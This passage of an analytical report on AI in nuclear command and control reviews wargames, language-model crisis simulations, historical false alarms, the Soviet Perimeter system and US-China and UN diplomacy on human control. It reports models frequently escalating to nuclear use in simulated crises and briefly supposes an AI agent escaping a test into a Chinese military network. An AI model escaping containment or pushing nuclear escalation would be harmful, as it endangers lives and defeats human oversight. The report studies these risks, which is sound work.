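- a way to attack the rival's NC3 and a known weakness in its own,
- only the way to attack,
- only the weakness, or
- neither.

They then recorded whether teams used nuclear weapons, put nuclear forces on alert, allowed lower commanders to fire, automated the launch, or began a counterforce campaign.

Earlier theories suggested three possibilities. Teams that feared for their own network might strike before they lost control of their weapons. Uncertainty about what cyber attacks can do might make everyone more cautious. Or teams might take risks because they trusted their own cyber weapon too much.

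| What the team had | Main effect on its choices | Danger this creates |
|---|---|---|
| A way into the rival's NC3 | More aggressive counterforce campaigns and more nuclear alerts | Inadvertent nuclear use |
| A weakness in its own NC3 | No immediate rush to use nuclear weapons first, but more delegation and automation | Accidental nuclear use |

The results fit the third theory best. They also support Gartzke and Lindsay's argument that a hidden intrusion is more dangerous than one the victim knows about. The second row of the table fits Horowitz's prediction that a state unsure of its ability to retaliate will automate more.

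Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, report that many players who could attack the rival's network did so, and that in one scenario between 11% and 21% of groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack. If the researchers divided the 115 teams evenly, each starting position had about 29 teams, so these percentages represent about three and six teams, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

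One objection is that the players knew nobody would die. Schneider and her co-authors reply that a game lasting several hours, with a detailed story and colleagues to persuade, is closer to a real crisis than a survey is. They cite Schelling's recollection that players in his games came to see the crisis as real, or as one that could be real. This is a reasonable defence of the finding about overconfidence, but it is less convincing for the finding about fear, because a game that cannot truly frighten its players may understate how fear would affect a government.

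The design also gave both countries equal strength. A state with a few dozen warheads and a much stronger rival might react more sharply to a weakness in its network. The researchers told teams that they had a way into the rival's network, so the game tests what people do with such access, not how often a state could obtain it. Under Schneider's later theory in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, the risk depends on the structure of the network, which this game did not vary.

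### Facing a rival whose AI is unknown

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two wargames from 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They played the leaders of Green State, whose ally had a maritime dispute with Purple State. Both Green and Purple had nuclear weapons and could retaliate after a first strike. One group received an intelligence estimate of how far Purple used AI in its armed forces and government, while the other was told that this was unknown.

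The organisers had scripted Purple's moves to worsen the crisis in each of three rounds. In the last round, Purple used conventional weapons against Green's intelligence satellites, early-warning radars and bomber bases, a clear case of entanglement.

In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24, which included diplomatic, economic, informational and military measures. The two groups' choices did not differ significantly. CSIS concludes that AI is not inherently escalatory, and that leaders will still look for ways to slow a crisis down.

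That conclusion is broader than the experiment supports. With about 15 people in each group, researchers would probably miss even a large difference, such as 30% of one group choosing a military response and 60% of the other. The experiment also compared known AI with unknown AI, so it cannot show what would happen if the rival had no AI.

The players' discussions, in which each group arrived at its own version of the security dilemma, may be more useful than the statistics. Players who knew nothing about Purple's AI wanted more surveillance to find out how Purple used it. Players in the other group also wanted more surveillance but recognised that Purple's automated warning systems might misclassify it as preparation for an attack.

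### Threats that a machine would carry out

A state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike may automate part of its launch process, as the Soviet Union did with its Perimeter system. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation could also help a state coerce others. Sceptics argue that nuclear threats rarely work for aggressive purposes because few people believe them. Attacking another nuclear-armed state invites retaliation, so people expect the leader to hold back at the last moment.

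Automation could remove that last moment. A computer takes no account of retaliation unless its programmers instruct it to. Schelling compared this kind of commitment to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, only the other can swerve to avoid a crash.

The experiment is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. President Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. Everyone first read a version with a vague warning, then at least one version in which Putin explicitly threatens to fire one or more nuclear weapons at Britain and other European countries. In the non-automated version, people control the launch. In the automated version, an AI system launches as soon as Russia's early-warning sensors detect the missiles or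 aircraft.

Explicit threats had a clear effect even without automation. In the first public sample, 35% of people thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the vague warning, and 56% thought so after an explicit threat. Support for using missiles and aircraft fell from 54% to 45%. The next table compares automated threats with explicit threats that a person would carry out.

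| Effect of automation | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 members of parliament, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised the perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crossed the line | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes | No clear effect |
| Reduced support for crossing the line | Yes | No clear effect | Yes, by about 9 percentage points |
| Raised the perceived chance of an accidental launch | Yes, by 13 percentage points | Yes | No clear effect |

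Participants in the first sample read that "a computer—rather than Putin" would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this sentence from the later studies because a real system might let someone override it.

Members of parliament (MPs) put the chance of nuclear use at 34% after the vague warning, 38.5% after the ordinary explicit threat and 39% after the automated one. Automation made them more willing to back down, but it did not make the threat noticeably more believable. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) say that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down, but the claim about credibility holds only for the public, not for the MPs.

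Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations for the MPs' answers, though the experiment tested neither. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, since nobody can bargain with it, and may have wanted to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought voters would forgive a retreat more easily if the MPs could point to an unprecedented machine.

The accident figures show a weakness in automated threats. A threat gives people a reason to hold back only if holding back makes them safer, and only to that extent. On average, the MPs put the chance of accidental nuclear use at 26% with a human in charge and 28% with a computer, even if NATO respected Putin's line. By their estimates, respecting the line lowered the risk of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points with a human in charge and 11 with a computer. In the first public sample, automation raised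 the risk by similar amounts whether or not NATO respected the line, so it added almost nothing to the safety gained by holding back. A machine that might fire even if its target complies is frightening, but it gives the target less reason to comply. The threat might still work if the target expected Russia to switch the machine off after the crisis.

People who read several versions of a story may guess what the researchers hope to find, but Schwartz and Horowitz cite research in which telling participants the hypothesis barely changed the results. They add that people who try to keep their answers consistent would make the effects look smaller. They also surveyed MPs because politicians and the public sometimes differ on nuclear questions.

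A harder problem is that the story tells readers that British and American intelligence have confirmed that the automated system is on. In a real crisis, Russia would have to prove this, and a government that suspected a bluff might ignore the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that uncertainty could weaken the effect and leave that question for future research. The results therefore show that some leaders might be tempted to automate, but provide little evidence of how often automation would work.

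### Trust in a machine's advice

Most military AI gives advice and leaves the decision to people, so automation bias may matter more in practice than automated launch. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied this bias through an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft, and some received advice from a human analyst or an AI system before giving a final answer.

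People with the least experience of AI tended slightly to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. An armed force that gives its officers a short introduction to AI might therefore make them overconfident in it. But most participants were civilians doing a simple task, and trained officers who expect false alarms may behave differently. Knowledge of AI may also matter less for other kinds of decision, since Schwartz and Horowitz found that it had no consistent effect on how people reacted to automated nuclear threats.

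### Language models as national leaders

Language models can play many more crises than people can, and researchers have begun to use them as players. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games between Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once.

The two countries resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more nuclear weapons and the other had larger conventional forces. Each turn went as follows:

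1. The model assessed the situation and its opponent.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced what it intended to do, then chose an action, which could be different.
4. Both sides' actions took effect at the same time.

The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. An action at the nuclear level had a 5% to 15% chance of turning into a more severe one by accident. The opponent saw the result but did not learn that it was an accident.

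In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached or passed the level Payne counts as nuclear use. The table gives each model's results over 14 appearances, counting a game against itself as two.

| Model | Reached the level of nuclear use | Reached the level of threats against cities | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | Once |
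| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | Twice, both by accident |

These figures may overstate how often nuclear weapons exploded. Payne counts every action from a limited nuclear strike upwards, but two of the higher actions are only threats: threatening major cities and demanding surrender, and giving a final warning. A model could thus be counted as reaching the level of nuclear use without firing anything.

Nuclear threats rarely made an opponent back down. The opponent reduced its level of force after only 25% of the 268 actions at the nuclear level. No model chose any of the eight listed concessions, even when it was losing.

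The rules help to explain this. The side that took the more severe action gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. Threats against cities had their full effect on territory only after either side had crossed the threshold of nuclear use. A model could see from earlier turns which actions had gained territory. In a real crisis, a concession might bring peace, but the game's scoring gave no credit for that.

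Some of the instructions also pushed the models towards attack. In one scenario, the models were told that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate", and that hesitating meant annihilation. In the threshold model, a leader who believed this would treat D1 as small, D2 as enormous and an attack as almost certain, and would therefore strike first. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war only once, on the fourth turn of this scenario, so the result is weak evidence of what a model would do if both sides could retaliate.

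### The effect of deadlines

GPT-5.2 escalated to nuclear use more often, and won more often, in games with a deadline. Without a deadline, it reached the level of nuclear use in one of six appearances and lost all four of its games against other models. In games that ended after 12 to 20 turns, it reached that level in all eight appearances and won six of eight games. Claude's record against other models fell from six wins in six games without a deadline to two in six with one.

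In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns, then chose several nuclear strikes on the battlefield just before the deadline. The accident rule turned these strikes into all-out war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, partly because GPT-5.2 had often done less than it threatened.

Chance alone would rarely produce such a large change in GPT-5.2's behaviour, but the deadline may not be the whole cause. Payne used different scenarios for the games with deadlines, including the one about a coming first strike and another about the violent overthrow of the government, and he acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from the scenario's. He thinks the deadline is the likelier cause because GPT-5.2 changed in the same way across several scenarios. A cleaner test would be to play each scenario with and without a deadline.

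The possibility matters for prevention because a government that expects to lose its second-strike capability, or its access to a rival's network, also faces a deadline. In Payne's scenarios about rising and declining powers, the models' stated reasons for escalating regularly included the need to act before the balance shifted. This matches the theory of preventive attack but may not confirm it, because the models were trained on a great deal of strategic writing and may have been repeating the theory.

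Payne anticipates the objection that the Cold War setting primed the models to behave like Cold War leaders. He replies that each model played both sides, and that the models behaved very differently in the same setting. This shows that the setting did not determine everything, but it could still have made all the models more aggressive. Payne also accepts that 21 games are too few to be confident of every result, and newer models may play differently.

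### Models answering single questions

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems by using many short questions with no winner. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about acquiring, preventing or limiting nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences. They gave each prompt five times to each of eight American and Chinese models, which produced about 380,000 answers.

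In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear force ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats. Gemini recommended nuclear force most often (1.9% of its answers), but it also recommended no escalation most often (58%).

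The answers also depended on details of the prompt:

- Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea.
- Three models recommended them more often after reading that the country's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible.
- All five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time.

The last figure is less bad than it sounds, because a model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time would give it five times in a row only 44% of the time. Even so, an official who asked only once could not tell whether the answer was the usual one.

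The pattern for North Korea is hard to judge because a weak country facing a strong one may have better reasons to rely on nuclear threats. Jensen and colleagues say their design cannot show whether the difference is strategically appropriate. But if analysts used such a model to predict what North Korea would do, the same tendency might lead them to overestimate the chance of attack and bring their government closer to striking first.

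Multiple-choice questions leave out compromises that a model might otherwise suggest. Jensen and colleagues defend the format because it lets them change one detail at a time and because military planners also give leaders a short list of options. They repeated some questions with "none of the above" added to check how much the list mattered. They also shuffled the options each time, since models tend to favour certain positions.

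Jensen and colleagues cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English. Allies using the same model in different languages could therefore get different advice in the same crisis.

### Comparing people with models

The available figures for the models in Payne's games and for people measure different things, so they are not directly comparable, although the models seem far more likely to use nuclear weapons.

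| Experiment | Who decided | Nuclear choices |
|---|---|---|
| *Hacking Nuclear Stability* | Teams of people | In one scenario, 11% to 21% of teams able to attack the rival's NC3 launched a nuclear attack |
| Payne | Models playing whole games | At least one side reached the level of nuclear use in 95% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Models answering single questions | No model recommended nuclear force in more than 1.9% of answers |

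Each side has many chances to escalate during a game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 decisions in each. If every decision had an independent 1.9% chance of being a nuclear attack, about 45% of games would include at least one. The length of the games could explain a good part of the gap between the last two rows. The scoring rules and the more desperate stories may explain much of the rest.

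Only a few studies have put people and models into the same crisis. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues compared national-security experts with older models, including GPT-4, in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed. The game had no nuclear options, so it cannot show whether models are more likely than people to use nuclear weapons. In another 2024 study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

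### What the models' choices are evidence of

How a model plays a wargame is weak evidence of how a government would behave. A leader has to live with the consequences, listens to advisers who disagree, and may be too frightened to act, while a model has only the prompt and the patterns it learned from text. The models also differ so much from one another that they cannot all be good imitations of people. Payne thinks models could become a useful tool for studying crises, but only after researchers have checked where their choices match those of people.

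The same experiments are more relevant to AI that advises governments, because the model's own tendencies matter there. According to Jensen and colleagues, all nine nuclear-armed states except North Korea and Israel have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. That promise does not cover the assessments and options that reach a leader, and the United States has already used a language model for work on intelligence and targets in its campaign against Iran.

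The choice of model could affect a crisis before any leader made a decision. If a staff asked for advice on ten escalation questions and the answers were independent, a model that recommended nuclear options 8% of the time would have a 57% chance of doing so at least once. At a rate of 23%, the chance would be 93%. Officers might reject the advice, but those who trust the model too much would be less likely to.

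Staff could easily reduce some of this risk by asking the same question several times, shuffling the options, changing the name of the country and comparing several models, as Jensen and colleagues recommend for testing. These checks would expose unstable answers, but not a bias that all the models share because their training data is similar.

None of these experiments measures how an AI adviser changes what people decide in a nuclear crisis. Researchers could test this by running a wargame like the one in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* and giving an AI adviser to randomly chosen teams. The European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* urges governments and other funders to support more experimental wargames that show how people and machines work together under pressure.

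## Warning and command systems in service

Since 1979, some officers in missile-warning centres have had to decide within minutes whether an attack on their screens was real. Unlike players in a wargame, they knew that people could die. These incidents, and others in which weapons hit the wrong target or lost contact, are the closest thing to a field test of automated warning and command.

### The record of failures

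On 9 November 1979, screens at four American command posts, including the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), showed a large Soviet missile attack. An exercise scenario had got into the live warning computers. Officers checked with the crews of the warning satellites and radars, learned that no sensor had detected a missile, and dismissed the warning within about six minutes. By then, fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off, though the president was not aboard. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) explains that the US system moves through a series of conferences as evidence of an attack grows firmer. In 1979, officers held the conference that assesses a threat but not the later one that coordinates a response.

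On 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, showed submarine-launched missiles approaching. The numbers kept changing, and NORAD's own displays showed nothing. Bomber crews started their engines before officers confirmed that no sensor had detected a launch. A 46-cent computer chip had failed in the equipment that sent data from NORAD to the other command posts. To test the link, the equipment continually sent messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the faulty chip turned some zeros into twos. The fault recurred three days later.

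On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The satellite's sensors had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as rocket flames. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a false alarm to his superiors. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that ground radars showed nothing. The public account relies heavily on his interviews. Petrov controlled no weapons, so his superiors might have caught the error even if he had not. His first reason could also have been wrong, because an attack on the country's leaders might begin with only a few missiles.

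A command network can also lose contact with its weapons. On 23 October 2010, launch crews at Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear missiles, a ninth of the American land-based force, for most of an hour. A badly seated circuit card in one launch centre was sending signals at the wrong moments, which disrupted signals from the other centres. Crews cleared the fault by shutting down and restarting equipment. The Air Force said an aircraft could still have launched the missiles. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, pointed out that the crews could not have detected an attempt by someone else to launch them.

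On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery mistook a British Tornado for a missile homing in on its radar and shot it down, killing both crew members. The aircraft's identification signal was apparently not working, and the battery had no link to the wider network, which might have recognised the plane. On 2 April Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. The board also noted that allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles. The system therefore had far more chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft than to identify an enemy missile correctly.

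In 1979, 1980 and 1983, officers had a few minutes and a separate source of data to check, while the Patriot crews had less time and little other information. Time and independent sensors may therefore protect against false warnings more reliably than human judgement alone, which can fail even when the computer is right. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's computers had correctly shown the airliner climbing, while crew members under stress reported that it was descending. Hays instead cites the incident as an example of automation leaving too little time to deliberate.

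The three nuclear alarms are weak evidence of safety, even though none led to a launch. That record is statistically compatible with a launch risk as high as 63% per alarm, and none of the alarms came during a confrontation as severe as the Cuban missile crisis.

### Perimeter

In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders feared that an American first strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. Soviet engineers built a system called Perimeter, which entered service around 1985. Its command rockets, kept in well-protected silos, would broadcast launch orders in flight to nuclear missiles across the country, even if the attack had destroyed the usual communication links.

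The best-known account is David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on interviews with Valery Yarynich, an officer who worked on the system. In this account, Perimeter worked in four steps:

1. Soviet leaders switched the system on in a crisis.
2. Sensors looked for the light, shaking and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. The system checked whether its links to the military leadership still worked.
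4. If there had been explosions and the links were dead, a few officers in a deep bunker gained the authority to fire the command rockets.

Some former Soviet officials said that Perimeter could fire without anyone in the bunker, while others said that the designers had considered this version and the leadership had rejected it. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty, but outsiders cannot confirm this or tell how much of the system remains or whether Russia has added modern AI.

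Perimeter's effect on stability is also disputed. The Soviet Union kept the system secret, so it could not deter an American attack as a visible commitment would. Yarynich thought its value lay in restraining Soviet leaders. A leader who knew that retaliation would follow even after his death had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. On this view, Perimeter protected the Soviet second-strike capability and made a mistaken launch less likely.

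The argument is sound as long as both of the system's conditions indicate a nuclear first strike. In a conventional war, however, an enemy might cut the links to the leadership to hamper non-nuclear forces. A single nuclear explosion, perhaps an accident at a damaged base, could then satisfy the other condition. The officers in the bunker, if they exist, would have to recognise the mistake without being able to call anyone.

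North Korea's 2022 nuclear law is similarly ambiguous. It provides for an "automatic" nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system. "Automatic" could mean that a machine would launch the strike or that local commanders would do so under standing orders, which would require no AI.

### How much an alarm proves

Whether an officer should believe an alarm depends on how likely an attack is, as well as on how good the detector is. Let a be the chance of an attack on a given day and f the chance of a false alarm on a day without one. If the detector never misses an attack and a and f are both small, the chance that an alarm is real is about

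a / (a + f)

A detector that gives one false alarm in ten years has about a 1 in 3,650 chance of giving one on any given day. If the chance of an attack on a peacetime day is one in a million, only about 0.4% of alarms are real.

| Chance that an alarm is real | One false alarm in 10 years | One false alarm in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Peacetime, with a one-in-a-million chance of attack each day | 0.4% | 3.5% |
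| Crisis, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of attack each day | 78% | 97% |

In peacetime, better warning should have a calming effect. AI that removed nine in ten false alarms would spare commanders many frightening minutes. Officers would still have good reason to doubt each remaining alarm, because more than 96% of even the better detector's alarms are false.

In a crisis, the same improvement makes a false alarm more persuasive. Suppose leaders would fire on warning only if they were at least 90% sure an attack was under way. With the older detector they would wait, because its alarms are 78% likely to be real. With the better detector they would fire on any alarm, including the 3% that are false. Over a 30-day crisis, the chance of a mistaken launch would rise from zero to about 0.08%, a small chance of an enormous loss. A state that can retaliate after absorbing an attack can avoid a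 mistaken launch by waiting for the first explosions, so a secure second-strike capability makes false alarms less dangerous as well as deterring real attacks.

The percentages for a crisis also depend on the daily chance of attack, which nobody can measure. If that chance is one in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, the older detector's alarms are real only 27% of the time. A crisis may also produce more false alarms, because rivals disperse launchers, hold exercises and jam sensors. If false alarms became ten times as common, the better detector's alarms would be real only 78% of the time.

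A second kind of sensor can help more than a better version of the first. If a radar wrongly confirmed only one in a hundred of the older satellite detector's false alarms, an alarm from both sensors would be real 27% of the time in peacetime and 99.7% in a crisis. This assumes that nothing can deceive both sensors at once. The 1979 exercise scenario reached every command post's screens because the posts all relied on the same computers. AI that combines data from many sensors could create a similar weakness if leaders saw only its conclusion. Officers should therefore still be able to question each sensor's crew directly, as they did in 1979.

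### The shortage of attack data

Warning satellites have recorded missile tests, space launches and conventional missile attacks, so developers have plenty of data for training software to recognize a burning rocket engine. But no satellite has recorded hundreds of nuclear missiles rising within minutes while an enemy jams the sensors and detonates weapons in space. For such an attack, as Horowitz points out, developers must rely on simulations, which contain only the conditions their designers thought to include.

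Unusual false alarms are just as hard to prepare for. A program trained on satellite data from before September 1983 might have had no example of the alignment of sun, cloud and orbit that misled the Soviet system. The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 came from a training exercise and a faulty chip, so better recognition of rockets would not have prevented either.

Years of operation without a false alarm cannot prove that a detector is reliable enough. To be 95% confident that it averages no more than one false alarm a century, its owner would have to run it for about 300 years without any. Running its software on 30 satellites for ten years would produce 300 satellite-years of data, but a flaw in the software could affect all the satellites at once.

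### Where nuclear-armed states use AI now

American missile warning has relied on automation since the 1950s. Hays describes early air-defence computers that processed radar data, and satellites that could automatically detect a missile's heat by the 1970s. AI that learns from data is newer, and specialists disagree about how much NC3 uses it.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, September 2025) found no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems or its formal procedures for nuclear decisions. Shanahan is a retired US Air Force general who led Project Maven, the Pentagon's first large effort to analyse drone video with AI. A year later, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association wrote that the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces were racing to add AI to their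 nuclear command systems. Kimball names no system, so his claim is hard to check. The two may also be referring to different systems, since Shanahan considers it almost certain that AI will enter systems that feed information to NC3.

The United States has published the most about AI in these systems. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of the command responsible for nuclear forces, told Congress that it would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". According to Hays, the Missile Defense Agency has also experimented with AI that distinguishes missile paths in cluttered data. But he finds that the United States has made no explicit decision to use AI at the critical decision points of NC3. Scharre and Depp reported in June 2026 that the Pentagon was adding AI to NC3 cybersecurity, while nuclear uses in general were "taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence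 and office work. The cybersecurity work fits the test results on software flaws, which suggest that AI is already useful for that kind of defence.

Official statements mostly concern who makes the final decision and reveal little about the machines that support it.

| State | Official position on human control |
|---|---|
| United States | A human stays in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision |
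| Britain and France | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing the decision |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| India | Humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Russia and Pakistan | Some form of statement that people will stay in control, according to Jensen and colleagues |
| Israel and North Korea | No such statement, according to Jensen and colleagues |

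India's delegate stated the country's position in a speech to the UN on 19 October 2026 and also said that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges @UN Disarmament Debate* (2026). Anything more specific about China or Russia is mostly inference. The Pentagon believes that China is building satellites and radars that would let it launch on warning. Such a posture would give China a reason to use AI for faster analysis, but that is not evidence that it does so.

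AI could also influence a nuclear decision without being part of NC3. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, Shanahan writes, and many more conventional sensors and networks pass information to them. An analyst might use a language model to summarise reports on enemy submarines. That summary might shape the advice given to the president, who would not know that a machine had written the summary. Shanahan recommends that officials disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, describes AI as creeping into early warning and reconnaissance, and says it is hard to tell when people lose control, according to Boston 25 News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*.

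### The American and Chinese promises

The United States made its promise in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, an official statement of nuclear policy. According to the former officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pentagon officials found the idea odd when McGuire suggested it at the White House in 2021. McGuire thinks it got into the review partly because they had more pressing concerns. Washington then spent about two years seeking a similar statement from China.

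On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Vaddi hesitates to call this an agreement, because the two governments only included the same sentence in their separate accounts of the meeting, but he considers it a win. McGuire adds that China seldom makes commitments on nuclear policy.

The American policy extends to actions critical to "informing" a decision, which should include judging whether an attack is real, but the joint statement covers only the decision itself. The statement rules out a machine that launches on its own but leaves the risk of automation bias, since a president might still act on an AI system's false report.

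McGuire would object to a broader ban. He considers the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong, because AI could greatly improve early warning. The peacetime figures in the rare-event example support his view. But if AI enters warning systems, the promise of human control depends on whether operators can question its output.

Neither government can verify the other's promise. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts AI with the missiles limited by a 1987 treaty. The treaty banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked alike from the outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement exists for software. Even if a state let inspectors examine its launch computers, it could install different code after they left.

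The promise is therefore weak protection against a government determined to break it. It may work better against gradual change, because officers and lawmakers can cite it when a contractor proposes to automate one more step. American officials can also cite the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, in which Congress wrote that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the principle that carrying out a launch order requires positive human action (quoted in Hays).

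### The UN resolution and the Rome appeal

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution demands that people keep control and oversight of these systems until nuclear weapons no longer exist. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that AI will not by itself initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons.

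The Assembly's disarmament committee had approved the draft on 6 November by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine opponents listed in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The other three were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. According to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026), every nuclear-weapon state opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, which is not among the nine, must have abstained.

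The United States, Britain and France voted against the principle even though all three already state it as their own policy. They may have objected to a demand from states without nuclear weapons, or to the resolution's emphasis on disarmament. Shanahan records an earlier sign of the same reluctance. A draft American declaration on military AI promised human control over nuclear weapons, but the published version did not mention nuclear weapons.

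The resolution is broader than the US-China statement because it applies to the whole command system, not only the launch decision. It also expresses concern about shorter decision times and misleading AI outputs. But General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, and this one provides for no inspections and asks governments only for voluntary reports on their policies. Because it does not define human control, a state could claim to comply even if an officer had ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, published by the Observer Research Foundation, calls the resolution a cautious step limited by rivalry and by the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons. The Assembly put the subject on the agenda for its next session, which began in September 2026.

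In July 2026, Nobel laureates, AI specialists and nuclear experts issued an appeal from Rome calling on governments to work with AI developers to prevent the reckless integration of AI into nuclear operations. The signatories do not command nuclear forces, so the appeal creates no verifiable commitment, and every operational risk remains until governments act on it. The appeal may be most useful for involving AI companies, which know more than most diplomats about how their models fail.

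Kimball, who spoke at a July session on nuclear weapons and AI, thinks the promise of human control is necessary but not enough, because states haven't agreed on definitions or enforcement. He proposes technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers in command systems that would block AI actions leading to nuclear escalation. A barrier that physically prevents software from sending a launch message would be stronger than an instruction not to send one, but it would not stop a person from acting on a false report. For that reason, Kimball also wants states to give up plans for prompt retaliation. Leaders who no longer had to act before the first missile landed would have time to identify a false alarm.

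### The US-China channel and the Shenzhen meeting

After President Trump and President Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. The channel could help with events that neither government intended. For example, if an AI agent escaped from a test and entered a Chinese military network, Washington could explain before Beijing concluded that an attack had begun. The explanation would help only if Beijing believed it, and a government planning a real attack would have reason to send the same message. The channel would help with a false alarm in one country's own warning system only if that country's leaders used it to ask the other side in time.

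The United States and China had launched a new AI dialogue by 11 November, according to an earlier report linked in *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide on Major Military Actions* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

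The Chinese account is less specific than Bessent's, whereas in 2024 both governments published the same sentence. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". This is compatible with Bessent's description but does not mention military decisions.

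If Bessent's account is accurate, the new understanding covers conventional as well as nuclear operations, so it could also reduce the risk from entanglement. But "involved" is a weaker requirement than "control", since an officer who approved a list of 500 targets in an hour would still be involved. Nobody has said which actions count as major, either. The understanding is also at least as hard to verify as the 2024 statement, because it would apply to far more systems.

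A binding agreement seems unlikely soon. Trump rejected global AI regulation during the same visit, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He and Xi also met with President Putin, and Trump spoke at the meeting about reducing nuclear weapons and the risk of their use. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reports that analysts expected no major agreement from it. Trump and Xi should have another chance at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

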